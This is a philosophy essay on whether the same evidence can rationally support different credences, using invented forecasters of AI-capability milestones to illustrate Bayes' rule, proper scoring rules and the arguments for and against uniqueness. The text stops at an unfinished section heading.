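# Can the same evidence justify different AI timelines? Uniqueness and permissivism about rational credence

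## Credences, shared evidence and the two views

Uniqueness and permissivism are opposed views in epistemology, the study of knowledge and rational belief. Uniqueness is the view that any body of evidence allows only one rational attitude to a given claim, while permissivists think some bodies of evidence allow several. The disagreement matters in practice whenever well-informed people reach different probabilities from the same evidence, as they regularly do when they forecast the arrival of advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

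Two invented forecasters, Ruth and Paul, have read the same reports, with the same test results, figures on computing power and investment, and surveys of experts. When a colleague asks how likely it is that AI will reach a certain milestone by the end of 2035, Ruth answers 20% and Paul answers 50%, and each can give detailed reasons. If uniqueness is true and they really do share their evidence, at least one of them is not rational. If permissivism is true, they may both be rational, though they aren't guaranteed to be.

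### Credences and how evidence moves them

Ruth's 20% and Paul's 50% are credences, or degrees of belief in a claim on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Credences are more fine-grained than outright beliefs. Neither forecaster believes outright that the milestone will arrive by 2035, so a survey that offered only "yes", "no" and "undecided" might not show their disagreement.

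An AI timeline is a probability distribution over dates, and each of these numbers describes only part of it. The forecaster divides a total probability of 1 among the years in which the milestone might arrive and the possibility that it never does. Ruth's probabilities for the years up to the end of 2035 add up to 0.2, and Paul's add up to 0.5. The end of 2035 is therefore Paul's median, the date by which he thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. Ruth's median is later, but her 0.2 does not determine how much later. It could be 2045 or 2090, and if she gives more than half of her probability to "never", she has no median date. Two forecasters could also give the same probability for arrival by 2035 but different probabilities for arrival by 2060.

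Bayes' rule is the standard account of how evidence should change a credence, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Ruth's odds are 0.2 / 0.8, or 1 to 4, and Paul's are 1 to 1. The rule is then a multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

The prior odds are those the person held before taking the evidence into account, and the posterior odds are those she should hold afterwards. The Bayes factor is the probability of getting that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. Suppose a new report comes out, and both forecasters judge that such a report is twice as likely if the milestone will arrive by 2035 as otherwise, so the Bayes factor is 2. Ruth's odds were 1 to 4 and are now 1 to 2, a credence of about 33%. Paul's were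 1 to 1 and are now 2 to 1, about 67%. Both have followed the rule on the same evidence, and Paul's odds are still four times Ruth's.

Very strong evidence would bring Ruth's and Paul's credences close enough for most purposes. A Bayes factor of 1,000 would put Ruth at 99.6% and Paul at 99.9%. But if anyone had evidence that strong about 2035, the question would be almost settled.

Working backwards with the same arithmetic shows that the gap could have come from different starting odds or different Bayes factors. Perhaps Ruth came to the original reports with odds of 1 to 16 (about 6%) and Paul with odds of 1 to 4, and both gave the reports a Bayes factor of 4. Or perhaps both began at 1 to 4, and Paul gave the reports a factor of 4 while Ruth thought them just as likely whether or not the milestone was near, a factor of 1. In both cases, Ruth ends at 20% and Paul at 50%. Bayes' rule does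 not fix the starting odds, and in a case like this it does not fix the Bayes factor either, since someone has to judge how probable such reports would be if the milestone were far off.

For this reason one can accept Bayes' rule and still hold either view. Titelbaum and Kopec's *When Rational Reasoners Reason Differently* describes the choice between them in terms of a hypothetical prior, the probabilities a person would assign before she had any evidence, including how likely each piece of evidence would be on each hypothesis. This prior represents her epistemic standards, meaning how she gets from evidence to credences. In their terminology, Objective Bayesians think only one hypothetical prior is rational, which implies uniqueness. Subjective Bayesians think several are, so two rational people can apply Bayes' rule to the same evidence and reach different credences.

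### What accuracy can and cannot settle

We can score the forecasts in 2036, once we know the outcome. Forecasters most often use the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the square of the difference between the credence and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. The last two columns below give the average score that each forecaster expects for each credence, given his or her own probabilities.

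| Credence | Score if the milestone arrives | Score if it does not | Score Ruth expects | Score Paul expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Ruth's expected score of 0.16, for instance, is 0.2 × 0.64 plus 0.8 × 0.04. She expects her credence to score better than Paul's by 0.09, and he expects his to score better than hers by the same amount, which is the square of the gap between their credences. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a person always expects her own credence to score better than any other. A proper rule rewards honesty, because nobody can improve her expected score by announcing a credence she does not hold. For the same reason, it gives neither Ruth nor Paul grounds for adopting the other's credence.

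The outcome will not show who was rational either. If the milestone arrives, Paul will have been more accurate, with an error score of 0.25 against 0.64. But someone who assigns a probability of one in six to rolling a six on a fair die has made no mistake if a six comes up. We can learn something about a forecaster's method from a long record of scored forecasts, but very little from one event.

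### The two views, stated exactly

Total evidence is everything a person has to go on, background knowledge included. With that term in hand:

- Uniqueness: for any total evidence and any claim, exactly one attitude to the claim is rational.
- Permissivism: for some total evidence and some claim, more than one attitude to the claim is rational.

Some philosophers write "at most one" in the first definition. Ross (2021), in *Alleged Counterexamples to Uniqueness*, does so to allow for cases where no response to the evidence is rational. The difference doesn't affect Ruth and Paul's case, since on both versions two people with the same total evidence cannot both be rational if one has a credence of 20% and the other 50%.

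Jackson and LaFore (2024) stress in *Permissivism, Underdetermination, and Evidence* that uniqueness is a universal claim and permissivism an existential one. A permissivist therefore need not think that evidence often allows more than one attitude. She can agree, for example, that everyone who knows a coin is fair should give heads a credence of 0.5. *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* uses the term "permissive case" for a claim and a body of evidence that together allow two or more attitudes. One permissive case is enough to refute uniqueness, even if the case is merely possible. Jackson's *Permissivist Evidentialism* puts "necessarily" into the definition of uniqueness and "possibly" into that of permissivism, which is why invented jurors and forecasters can count as evidence in the debate.

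Uniqueness is therefore much more useful than permissivism for judging Ruth and Paul. If they share their total evidence, uniqueness implies that at most one of their credences is rational. Permissivism gives no verdict until someone shows that the evidence permits both of these particular credences.

### Where the debate came from

Jackson traces permissivism back at least to William James, who argued in 1896 that some questions are rationally undecidable. The modern debate took shape around 2000. In *Nominalism, Naturalism, Epistemic Relativism* (2001), Gideon Rosen wrote that "it should be obvious that reasonable people can disagree", even over a single body of evidence. His examples were divided juries and palaeontologists who argue about what killed the dinosaurs. In "Epistemic Permissiveness" (2005), Roger White replied that if the evidence permitted more than one opinion, holding any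 one of them would be arbitrary. White took the word "uniqueness" from Richard Feldman, whose "Reasonable Religious Disagreements" had circulated as a draft for years before it was published in 2007.

Titelbaum and Kopec point out that Feldman's thesis is about what a body of evidence justifies, while White's is about what a person with that evidence may rationally think. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of exactly 0.7. One might still think it absurd to call a person irrational for having a credence of 0.68, since no one can work out a credence from evidence to the second decimal place. Someone who allows this leeway accepts Feldman's thesis but rejects White's. Titelbaum and Kopec go much further. They deny that there is any fact about how strongly evidence supports a claim until one specifies a method of reasoning, except in special cases such as strict logical entailment.

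Kopec and Titelbaum's survey *The Uniqueness Thesis* (2016) collects the main arguments and purported counterexamples. Ross later defended uniqueness against five of those counterexamples, rejecting four and slightly amending uniqueness to accommodate the fifth.

### How much permission, and for whom

"Permissivism" covers a family of views, and an argument for one member can leave the others untouched.

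Much of the literature is about belief, where the options are to believe, disbelieve or suspend judgement, but AI forecasters work with credences. A philosopher might accept permissivism about credences and reject it about beliefs, for instance by holding that certain evidence permits a range of high credences but makes belief the only rational verdict. Feldman advises suspending judgement when the evidence is complicated or evenly balanced, but it is less clear what that would mean for someone who has to give a colleague a probability. One candidate is an imprecise credence, a single attitude that covers a range of numbers.

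A second distinction concerns the number of people involved. Interpersonal permissivism is the view that two people with the same evidence may rationally differ. Intrapersonal permissivism is the stronger view that one person may have several rational options at once, so that Ruth could go from 20% to 50% overnight, with no new evidence, and be rational on both days. Many permissivists accept only the weaker view. They say that rational credence depends on both evidence and epistemic standards, such as how much weight a person gives to simple explanations over detailed ones, or to finding truths over avoiding errors. On this view, Ruth's standards applied to the evidence yield only 20%, while Paul's yield 50%. Jackson and LaFore describe this as underdetermination, since the evidence alone does not fix the rational attitude, though the evidence and the standards together may fix it completely.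 According to Thomas Kelly, White's arguments do not count against interpersonal permissivism. Dogramaci and Horowitz take up that challenge in *An Argument for Uniqueness About Evidential Support* (2016) and argue for uniqueness between persons.

Permissive views also differ in the width of the permissible range, which is the set of credences that are each rational on given evidence. A range from 0.19 to 0.21 would refute uniqueness about credences, as would a range from 0.2 to 0.5, but the first is too narrow to include both Ruth's and Paul's credences. Their gap of thirty percentage points needs wide permission. The leeway that Titelbaum and Kopec describe around 0.7 is narrow permission, a concession to the limits of human precision. The widest permission is what White calls extreme permissivism, on which the same evidence can make it rational to believe a claim and rational to believe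 its negation. Arguments for permissivism, if they succeed, often establish only that the range contains more than one credence.

### What a real disagreement must show

When two people give different probabilities, their disagreement counts against uniqueness only if they are assessing the same claim, have the same total evidence, and have made no errors in reasoning.

The first condition often fails in AI forecasting because forecasters use different milestones, some much more demanding than others. One common milestone is an automated coder, roughly a system that can do all the programming at a leading AI company. Another is the automation of remote work, which requires AI that can do any job a person can do through a computer. A third is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no agreed definition. Some forecasters mean a system that matches ordinary people at most intellectual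 tasks, some require it to match experts at all of them, and some include physical work. Programming is itself work that people do through a computer, so a system that could do all remote work could also do the programming. A coherent forecaster therefore cannot give the automation of remote work a higher probability than an automated coder by the same date. If Paul's 50% was for an automated coder and Ruth's 20% was for all remote work, they have not disagreed, since one person could hold both credences. Even forecasters who use the same label may mean different things by it, because "AI can do this work" and "AI does this work across the economy" may become true years apart.

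Shared evidence is harder to secure, because people who have read the same reports can still have different evidence. Greco and Hedden, in *Uniqueness and Metaepistemology*, note that jurors' total evidence includes background information and experience that neither the prosecution nor the defence presented. In Ross's example, one juror may have learned from experience that people who behave in a certain way are lying, and another may not. Suppose Ruth spent ten years at a software firm and saw most launch dates slip, while Paul has worked every day for a year with AI systems that write code. These experiences bear on their credences about 2035 but are not in the reports. Their opinions are evidence too. When Ruth learns that Paul, whom she respects, says 50%, she gains evidence she lacked when she first said 20%.

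Defenders of uniqueness can thus answer nearly any real case by pointing to some difference in what the two people know. This answer is fair, but if no two people ever share their total evidence, uniqueness never implies that one of two disagreeing forecasters is irrational. Ruth and Paul might both be fully rational even if uniqueness is true. Anyone who wants to use uniqueness to criticise real forecasters has to argue that the evidence they don't share is too slight to account for the gap between their credences.

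Ross's distinction between ideal and subideal rationality bears on the third condition, the absence of error. An ideally rational person makes no mistakes about what their evidence supports, while a subideally rational person may make some, as long as the result is not bad enough to count as irrational. Ross imagines two people with the same complex evidence who reach opposite conclusions because each trusts a different expert slightly too much. Both are sensible, but neither is ideally rational. Since Ross's uniqueness concerns only ideal rationality, he can agree with Rosen that a jury can be divided without any juror being unreasonable. So the fact that Ruth and Paul are both sensible does not refute uniqueness.

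Ruth's timeline would be incoherent if she gave the milestone a 25% chance of arriving by 2033 and a 20% chance by 2035, because anything that happens by 2033 has also happened by 2035. But rationality must require more than coherence here. Greco and Hedden observe that uniqueness would otherwise be obviously false, since almost any evidence is compatible with many coherent sets of credences. The dispute is over whether evidence also makes one coherent set more reasonable than the others. Suppose both timelines are coherent and differ only because Ruth gives more weight than Paul does to the slow spread of past technologies. A permissivist who answers that both weightings are ideally rational assumes what she needs to prove, as Ross says of a similar argument from epistemic standards. A defender of uniqueness who answers that either Ruth or Paul must be mistaken, without saying which or why,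 also assumes her conclusion.

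## The juror and the belief pill: is an optional opinion arbitrary?

White's "Epistemic Permissiveness" offers a way to criticise Ruth and Paul without first working out which of them is mistaken. White argues that if the evidence permitted both credences, neither Ruth nor Paul would have a good reason to hold one rather than the other.

White's main example is a juror who has heard all the evidence and has to form an opinion about whether the defendant is guilty. As a permissivist about the case, she thinks a rational person with her evidence could believe either that he is guilty or that he is innocent. White supposes that she can either weigh the evidence carefully and believe whatever she finds convincing, or swallow a pill that gives her one of the two beliefs at random. By her own account the evidence permits either belief, so the pill can't give her one that the evidence rules out.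 But only one of the beliefs is true, and if both are equally rational, she has no reason to expect that the rational belief she would reach by careful weighing is the true one. Weighing the evidence then seems to have no advantage over the pill. White thinks it obviously does, and that the juror should therefore stop thinking that the evidence permits both beliefs.

Podgorski, in *Dynamic Permissivism*, sets the reasoning out in steps, roughly as follows:

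1. If permissivism is true, people can sometimes know that they are in a permissive case and rationally keep their belief.
2. Anyone who thinks she is in a permissive case must view her belief as arbitrary from the standpoint of truth.
3. It is irrational to hold a belief that one views in this way.
4. So nobody can rationally keep a belief while knowing that the case is permissive, and permissivism is false.

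A permissivist could reject step 1 and say that permissive cases exist only for people who don't recognise them. White dismisses this reply quickly, and Podgorski knows of no permissivist who is happy to endorse it. It would mean that the juror could lose her right to a belief by learning that it is rational. It also fits badly with the usual motivation for permissivism, that we see reasonable people disagreeing all around us. Step 3 is hard to deny too, since to believe something is to take it to be true. Most of the debate is therefore about step 2.

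The argument changes when the pills contain credences. Suppose a third forecaster, Mira, has the same evidence as Ruth and Paul but hasn't settled on a number. She thinks 20% and 50% are both rational, and she expects neither to be more accurate than the other. If she measures accuracy by the Brier score, where lower is better, she can expect this only if her own credence is halfway between them, at 35%. She would then expect 20% and 50% to score 0.25 each, and 35% to score about 0.23. So if she is indifferent between the two pills, she already has a credence, and she expects it to do better than either. This doesn't refute permissivism, because 35% might be a third permitted credence, but Mira can't adopt Ruth's number or Paul's while staying neutral between them.

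### A juror's vote and a new witness

Some milder forms of permissivism let the juror either believe the defendant is guilty or suspend judgement. Others allow her a range of credences. White has separate arguments against these views.

In one of White's examples, a juror is convinced that the defendant did it but accepts that a rational person with the same evidence could have doubts. Legally, she may convict only if his guilt is beyond reasonable doubt. By her own account, doubt would be reasonable, so it seems she must vote to acquit a man she is sure is guilty. White thinks something has gone wrong if her vote conflicts with her belief in this way.

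It isn't clear that a juror is incoherent if she votes to convict while thinking that another rational juror could acquit on the same evidence. Appeal judges regularly uphold decisions they would not have made themselves, because a reasonable court could have made them, and this is not usually thought incoherent. The legal standard can also be read as a requirement on how confident the juror herself must be. But a similar problem is serious in forecasting. Suppose Ruth advises a ministry that will fund an emergency plan if the chance of the AI milestone arriving by 2035 is above 30%. Her estimate is 20%, which is a reason to advise against the plan, but she thinks an equally rational adviser could say 50%. If she sticks to her own number, a large decision depends on which rational adviser the ministry happened to hire, which is uncomfortable for a permissivist. However, the ministry would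 be in much the same position if uniqueness were true and nobody could tell which number was the rational one.

White's argument from new evidence is more damaging. Suppose the evidence permits any credence in guilt from 0.4 to 0.6, and one juror is at 0.6 while another is at 0.4. A new witness then gives testimony that is 2.25 times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if he is innocent. The first juror's odds of guilt rise from 3:2 to 27:8, a credence of about 0.77. The second juror's rise from 2:3 to 3:2, a credence of 0.6. Both applied Bayes' rule to a permitted credence, so 0.6 must be permitted after the testimony. But the first juror was already at 0.6 before it. If rationality requires only that she stay within the permitted range, she can agree that the testimony is incriminating and still leave her credence unchanged.

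A Bayes factor of 4 takes Ruth from 20% to 50% and Paul from 50% to 80%. Paul could instead stay at 50% by adopting the standards that led Ruth there. Forecasters face a similar temptation. Someone who has published an estimate and would rather not revise it can keep it through a run of surprising results by changing how much weight she gives to results of that kind.

The usual answer is that a person must apply the same standards before and after the new evidence arrives. Paul's standards permit only 80% now, so he can't adopt 50% just because Ruth's standards permit it. This answer works well for anyone who accepts only interpersonal permissivism. But Paul is supposed to think that Ruth's standards are as rational as his own, so why may he not switch to them?

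### Trusting one's own standards

Schoenfield gives the best-known answer in *Permission to Believe* (2014). On her account, people must regard their own epistemic standards as truth-conducive, meaning that they expect those standards to give them high confidence in truths and low confidence in falsehoods. If they didn't expect this of a way of weighing evidence, they wouldn't have it as their standards.

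The pill now looks bad however it works. If it changes the juror's belief but not her standards, she may end up with a belief that her standards reject. Since she trusts those standards, she should expect to do worse than if she had weighed the evidence. If the pill changes her standards too, she will be content afterwards, but she has to decide before taking it, when she doesn't expect the new standards to be as accurate as her current ones.

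Suppose Ruth is offered a pill that will leave her at 20% or 50% with equal chances. If she takes it, she expects an average Brier score of 0.205, halfway between the scores she expects for the two credences. That is worse than the 0.16 she expects if she declines. Paul expects 0.295 if he takes the pill and 0.25 if he declines. Both should refuse it, even if each thinks the other's credence is fully rational. For Schoenfield, Ruth thinks Paul's standards are as good as hers in one sense, because they are equally rational, but not in another, because she expects hers to be more accurate. If this is right, step 2 of the arbitrariness argument is false.

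White's side can ask why Ruth should expect her standards to be more accurate. Schoenfield admits that Ruth has no reason independent of the standards themselves. But she thinks a defender of uniqueness is no better off, because nobody can justify all their methods without relying on any of them. If someone asks the defender why his own standards should be the uniquely rational ones, he will have to use those standards to answer.

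The comparison is less even than this suggests. A defender of uniqueness can say that rational beliefs tend to be true, so if he has reasoned rationally, his belief is probably true. Ruth can't say this in a permissive case, because Paul's opposing view is rational too. Schoenfield makes this point herself. So Ruth has to claim to be more accurate than Paul but no more rational, and she can explain the difference only by repeating her reasons for 20%. The proper scoring rule doesn't help her, since under it everyone expects their own credence to be the most accurate, including someone who got hers from a pill.

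Permissivists who appeal to standards must also say which standards are rational. Podgorski points out a danger in counting too many or too few. If all standards are rational, we can't criticise someone who responds to evidence at random, provided she follows her own rules. If very few are, the view may not allow for the disagreements that made permissivism attractive. The reply to the pill doesn't show that Ruth's and Paul's standards are both rational.

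### The letter from the other university

People often get their standards by accident. The philosopher G. A. Cohen accepted the distinction between analytic truths, which are true by virtue of meaning (such as "all bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic ones. He noticed that he would probably have rejected it if he had done his graduate studies at Harvard instead of Oxford.

White turned this kind of case against permissivism by moving the discovery to before the student leaves home. She is undecided about the distinction. She knows that both departments will teach her the same arguments, and that she will rationally accept the distinction if she studies at Oxford and rationally reject it if she studies at Harvard. When Harvard rejects her and Oxford accepts her, she learns that she will rationally come to believe in the distinction. According to Bas van Fraassen's principle of Reflection,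 someone who knows that she will rationally hold an attitude in future, without having lost any information, should hold it already. This would mean that the student should start believing in the distinction when she opens the letter, even though an admissions letter is obviously not evidence about the nature of meaning.

Mira could be in the same position. She is at 35% and has applied for jobs at Ruth's institute and at Paul's. She knows that, after reading the same documents, she would come to say 20% at Ruth's and 50% at Paul's. Paul's institute makes her an offer. If she now moves to 50%, she has changed her AI timeline because of a job offer.

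Schoenfield replies that a permissivist should reject Reflection as it stands. We defer to our future selves for the same reason we defer to experts, and we shouldn't always defer to an expert just because the expert is rational and knows more. An atheist who thinks theism is rational may agree that a priest knows far more about the Bible, and still not defer to him about whether Jesus performed miracles, because the priest weighs the evidence differently. Under her amended principle, a person should defer to her future self only if the two have the same standards. Mira's future self will have Paul's standards, so Mira should stay at 35% until she has some evidence.

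But if Mira has no reason to defer to those standards now, why should she trust them once she has them? Schoenfield accepts the odd-looking result that we should refuse the pill but need not worry if we learn that we took it years ago. She thinks learning where a belief came from should shake our confidence when it suggests the belief may be irrational. In a permissive case it doesn't suggest this, because the other upbringing or the other university would also have produced a rational belief. Under a stricter rule, we should lose confidence in a belief whenever it would seem likely to be false if we set aside our own reasoning for it. Schoenfield shows that this rule would exclude permissive cases, even for a perfectly rational hermit whom nobody has influenced, and concludes that the rule is wrong. White could agree that the rule excludes permissive cases and conclude instead that there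 are none.

She also concedes that she is less confident that people may keep beliefs they acquired at graduate school than beliefs they grew up with. Standards from childhood have shaped most of what a person thinks, so they are unlikely to conflict with it. Standards picked up later may conflict with the person's other views without the person noticing, and beliefs based on them may then be irrational. This matters for AI forecasters because they learn as adults how far to extrapolate a trend in test results, often from their first colleagues in the field. If Mira joins Paul's institute and finds herself at 50%, she should at least check whether she would trust a trend of the same length and quality if it were about batteries or nuclear fusion.

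In "The Arbitrariness Objection against Permissivism", Ru Ye argues that permissivists can accept the arbitrariness. She doesn't think an appeal to standards removes it. On this approach, Ruth can keep her 20% while admitting that she would be at 50% if she had worked elsewhere and that she has no neutral argument for preferring 20%. This is more candid than saying that her confidence in her own standards settles the matter, but it is harder on other people. Ruth may be able to accept that her credence is arbitrary, but the ministry has to decide whether to fund the plan, and it has no standards of its own that would make 20% look more accurate than 50%.

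### Why rationality is worth having

In *Immoderately rational*, Horowitz (2013) asks more generally why we should expect rational opinions to be more accurate. She imagines someone who is looking for a birthday present for a little brother and is offered a treatment that would make him believe what his evidence supports, without losing any of that evidence. This seems an excellent present because it should make his opinions better, and a theory of rationality should be able to explain why.

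Horowitz thinks that uniqueness can explain it. If there is only one rational set of credences, someone who has it expects no other set to be more accurate. The most liberal form of permissivism, on which every coherent set of credences is rational, can explain it too, because being rational is what allows a person to expect her own credences to be the most accurate available. The views in between, which most permissivists hold, have trouble explaining it, because on these views evidence rules out some coherent sets of credences but leaves more than one.

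Suppose the evidence permits every credence from 0.2 to 0.5 and no others, and Ruth's credence is 0.2. She expects 0.5 to score worse than her own credence by 0.09, and 0.19 to score worse by only 0.0001. If she wants her brother's opinions to be accurate, she should therefore prefer him to be slightly irrational at 0.19 rather than fully rational at 0.5. The edge of the permissible range then seems to have nothing to do with accuracy, at least as Ruth sees it.

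This is a good objection to the view that each rational credence must look more accurate than each irrational one, but it is less clear that a permissivist has to hold that view. How much the treatment helps depends on where the brother starts. If he is at 0.95 because of films he has watched about robots, Ruth expects his credence to score worse than hers by about 0.56. A treatment that moves him anywhere from 0.2 to 0.5 reduces that gap to 0.09 or less. The treatment would be bad for a brother at 0.19, but very good for most brothers who need it.

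*Permissivism and the Truth-Connection* has a more systematic reply.

The paper distinguishes fine-grained and coarse-grained ways of classifying how people form beliefs. On the fine-grained classification, Ruth and Paul use different methods, which we should compare by their expected accuracy. On the coarse-grained one, they use the same method, reasoning rationally, and we should ask whether some alternative would be more accurate whatever happened. The incoherent timeline that gives 25% by 2033 and 20% by 2035 fails this second test, because replacing both figures with 22.5% improves the total Brier score whether the milestone arrives by 2033, between then and the end of 2035, or later. So we can say what is wrong with that timeline without taking Ruth's side or Paul's. But this example concerns only coherence, so permissivists who think some coherent timelines are irrational still have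 to explain what is wrong with those.

### One forecaster with two options

The appeal to standards supports the view that Ruth can rationally be at 20% while Paul is at 50%. It gives much less support to intrapersonal permissivism, the view that either credence would be rational for Ruth. If her standards and evidence together permit only 20%, then 50% isn't an option for her. If they permit both, she can't justify preferring one by appealing to her standards.

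Moving freely between the two would also cost her money. Suppose that on Monday she is at 50% and pays $50 for a ticket that pays $100 if the milestone arrives by the end of 2035. On Tuesday, with no new evidence, she is at 20% and sells the ticket for $20. Both prices were fair by her credence at the time, but she has lost $30 whether or not the milestone arrives. A disagreement between two people doesn't guarantee either of them a loss. If Paul buys the ticket from Ruth for $35, each expects to gain $15.

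On the extreme version of permissivism, one person may choose between believing a claim and believing its negation. Podgorski doubts that this fits what believing is like, because when the evidence on each side seems equally strong, we suspend judgement rather than form a belief. He finds a modest version more plausible, and mentions Thomas Kelly's suggestion that evidence might permit a credence of either 39% or 40%. A range that narrow is far too small to let Ruth choose between 20% and 50%.

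Some philosophers think the gap between the two kinds of permissivism is small. *In Defense of Intrapersonal Permissivism* argues that we can convert interpersonal cases into intrapersonal ones. One of its arguments adapts a test from the theory of rational choice. Suppose you can't say whether a career in law would be better for you than a career in medicine, and someone adds a small bonus to the law salary. If the two careers had been exactly equal, the bonus would make law better. Often you still can't say which is better, which suggests that the careers were hard to compare rather than equal. Two explanations may also be hard to compare, since one can be simpler while the other accounts for more of the data. Mira, thinking alone, could find the cases for a short and a long timeline hard to compare in the same way, as Ruth and Paul's dispute might suggest. But it doesn't follow that she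 may pick either number, because she might be required to choose something in between or to have an imprecise credence.

Elizabeth Jackson defends the intrapersonal view at greater length in *The Case for Epistemic Options*, a 2026 draft chapter for a book on permissivism. She says a person has epistemic options if, at one time, she can rationally adopt more than one belief-attitude to a claim on her evidence. Because the definition concerns a single time, Jackson could allow the initial choice and forbid later switching. She thinks such options are common, and that believing, disbelieving and withholding judgement are often all rational. In one of her examples, an investor considers a startup with fast growth and good founders, but a crowded market and no profits. The investor's trusted advisers disagree. Jackson thinks the investor could rationally believe that the company will succeed,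 believe that it will fail, or form no belief. She expects the same of other forecasts, including those about the future of AI.

In all these cases, she says, the evidence is of different kinds that don't add up neatly. A growth chart and an adviser's warning can't be measured on one scale, so the evidence need not point in a single direction. She argues that it then permits several attitudes. She also extends the familiar rule that we may believe the best explanation of our evidence. If two incompatible explanations are both very good and neither is better, she thinks we may believe either. Some say we should withhold judgement in all such cases, but she replies that we would then have hardly any beliefs about complicated matters.

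These arguments are about belief, and they are much weaker for someone who has to give a probability. Mira can have a credence of 35% without being a sceptic or picking an explanation. Suppose AI systems are improving quickly on tests but changing the economy slowly. Perhaps firms are taking time to reorganise, in which case Mira would give the milestone a 50% chance by 2035. Or perhaps the tests measure narrow skills, in which case she would give it 20%. If she thinks the two explanations are equally likely, her overall credence should be 0.5 × 0.5 plus 0.5 × 0.2, which is 35%. A permissivist can reply that the evidence doesn't force her to treat the explanations as equally likely, and perhaps it doesn't. But then the argument has to be about how she may divide her credence between them, and that isn't settled by both being good explanations. Jackson leaves the arbitrariness objection for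 her next chapter.

### Choosing for practical or moral reasons

If the evidence leaves a person with options, something else might decide between them. Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025), in *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*, argue that practical considerations, including moral ones, can do so. In their example, a passenger in Boston overhears that a train stops at Foxboro. If she is on holiday and hardly cares, it seems fine for her to believe it. If her career depends on reaching Foxboro quickly, it seems that she should check first. On Quanbeck and Worsnip's view, the evidence may permit either believing or suspending judgement, and the consequences of being wrong can then mean that she ought, all things considered, to suspend. The stakes don't change the epistemic standard on this view, whereas some philosophers conclude that high stakes raise the amount of evidence a justified belief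 requires.

This gives permissivists a partial answer to the charge of arbitrariness, because a person may have a good reason for choosing one permitted belief over another even if that reason isn't evidence. It wouldn't satisfy White, who asked what makes the chosen belief more likely to be true. There is also an old worry about whether anyone can believe things for practical reasons. Someone offered a million dollars to believe that 2 + 2 = 5 might wish she could, but she still wouldn't believe it. Kieval, in *Permission to believe is not permission to believe at will*, argues that permissivism doesn't imply that we can believe at will, so the evidence could permit two beliefs even if we couldn't simply pick one.

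Quanbeck and Worsnip defend their view for outright belief, and there is a good reason not to extend it to Paul's 50%. Suppose he thinks the evidence permits anything from 20% to 50%, and he chooses 50% because it would be terrible if the world were unprepared. The ministry then uses his number to decide whether to spend $3 billion on a plan that would prevent $10 billion of damage if the milestone arrived by 2035. The expected saving is $5 billion at 50%, which is more than the plan costs, but only $2 billion at 20%, which is less. The $10 billion already accounts for the damage, so if Paul has also let the damage raise his credence, the ministry is counting it twice. It can't correct for this unless he explains how he chose the number.

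## Two weather forecasts from the same data: does evidence support only one number?

If a weather forecaster announced both a 40% and a 60% chance of rain tomorrow in the same bulletin, listeners would assume that she had misread her notes or that the figures were for different towns. If she insisted that both were for the same town and the same hours, and that she had based them on the same data, they would think she had contradicted herself.

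Permissivists don't think anyone should talk like this. They think a person with those readings might rationally have a credence of 40% or of 60%, but nobody can have both at once. But if a listener asks how likely the readings make rain, it seems that a permissivist has to answer "40%, and also 60%". That sounds no better if one forecaster gives the first figure and a colleague gives the second. Weather services do publish different figures for the same day, often from much the same readings, but people usually conclude that one service has the better model, not that the readings support both figures.

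### The argument from support

This thought leads to a short argument for uniqueness about credences:

1. A credence in a claim is rational if and only if it matches the degree to which the person's total evidence supports the claim.
2. Any total evidence supports any claim to exactly one degree.
3. So, for any total evidence and any claim, exactly one credence is rational.

*In Defense of Conditional Uniqueness* (Demircioğlu 2021) sets out White's own version, which is about belief. It is rational to believe a claim if and only if one's total evidence supports it. If evidence supports a claim, it does so necessarily, whoever has the evidence. And evidence can't support both a claim and its negation. Suppose a juror rationally believes that the defendant is guilty. Her evidence must support his guilt, whoever has it, and can't also support his innocence. So nobody with that evidence can rationally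 believe that he is innocent.

White's version leaves open whether a second juror may suspend judgement. Demircioğlu argues that the juror may not, because suspending judgement is rational only if the evidence supports neither guilt nor innocence, and evidence that supports guilt doesn't meet that condition. The version for credences doesn't need this addition because it already covers every number. A permissivist has to reject one of its first two steps to avoid its conclusion.

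The most common reply to White is to deny that evidence supports a claim by itself. Thomas Kelly argues that it supports a claim only relative to something else, such as a person's priors. Suppose two forecasters look up how often it rained in this week of the year. Over the past forty years, 70 of the 280 days were wet, which gives odds of rain of 1 to 3. Over the past ten years, 30 of the 70 days were wet, which gives odds of 3 to 4. Both forecasters know both records, but one starts from the longer record because it covers more days, and the other starts from the shorter one because it is closer to today's climate. They agree that today's readings are twice as likely before a wet day as before a dry one, so each doubles the odds of rain. The first forecaster's odds become 2 to 3, which is a 40% chance of rain, and the second's become 3 to 2, which is 60%.

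A forecaster could report both figures without contradicting herself, provided she said which record each one started from. If all support is relative in this way, the argument proves only that two people with the same evidence and the same starting point should have the same credence, which interpersonal permissivists already accept. Meacham (2014), in *Impermissive Bayesianism*, calls the thesis they deny "Evidential Uniqueness" to stress that, on this thesis, the evidence alone fixes the rational attitude. Priors are only one candidate for what else might help fix it. Demircioğlu lists others that philosophers have proposed, including a person's interpretation of the evidence, her language, her social surroundings and her practical interests.

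Greco and Hedden show that uniqueness can be true even when considerations such as the size of a record and how recent it is conflict. Perhaps there is exactly one right way to weigh them, but it is indeterminate which. If a house is on a vague boundary between two villages, there may be no fact about which village it is in, but it isn't in both. Similarly, there may be no fact about whether 40% or 60% is the rational credence, but it would still be wrong to say that both are. So besides pointing to the conflict, a permissivist needs some reason to think there are two right weightings rather than a single indeterminate one.

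A weaker premise may be enough to exclude the most extreme cases. *Extreme Permissivism Revisited* argues against the view that the same evidence can make it rational to believe a claim and also rational to believe its negation. It replaces White's assumption about support with one that roughly requires people to agree only about how likely the evidence is given each hypothesis. The two forecasters meet that requirement but still reach 40% and 60%.

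If support is relative to standards, a permissivist can no longer say that the evidence supports a number without specifying a standard. She can still say that the evidence is against someone who claims that the earth is flat, because it is against him on every reasonable standard. But when Ruth says that the evidence supports 20%, she means that it does by her standards, and Paul can agree with her.

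### Less than a perfect match

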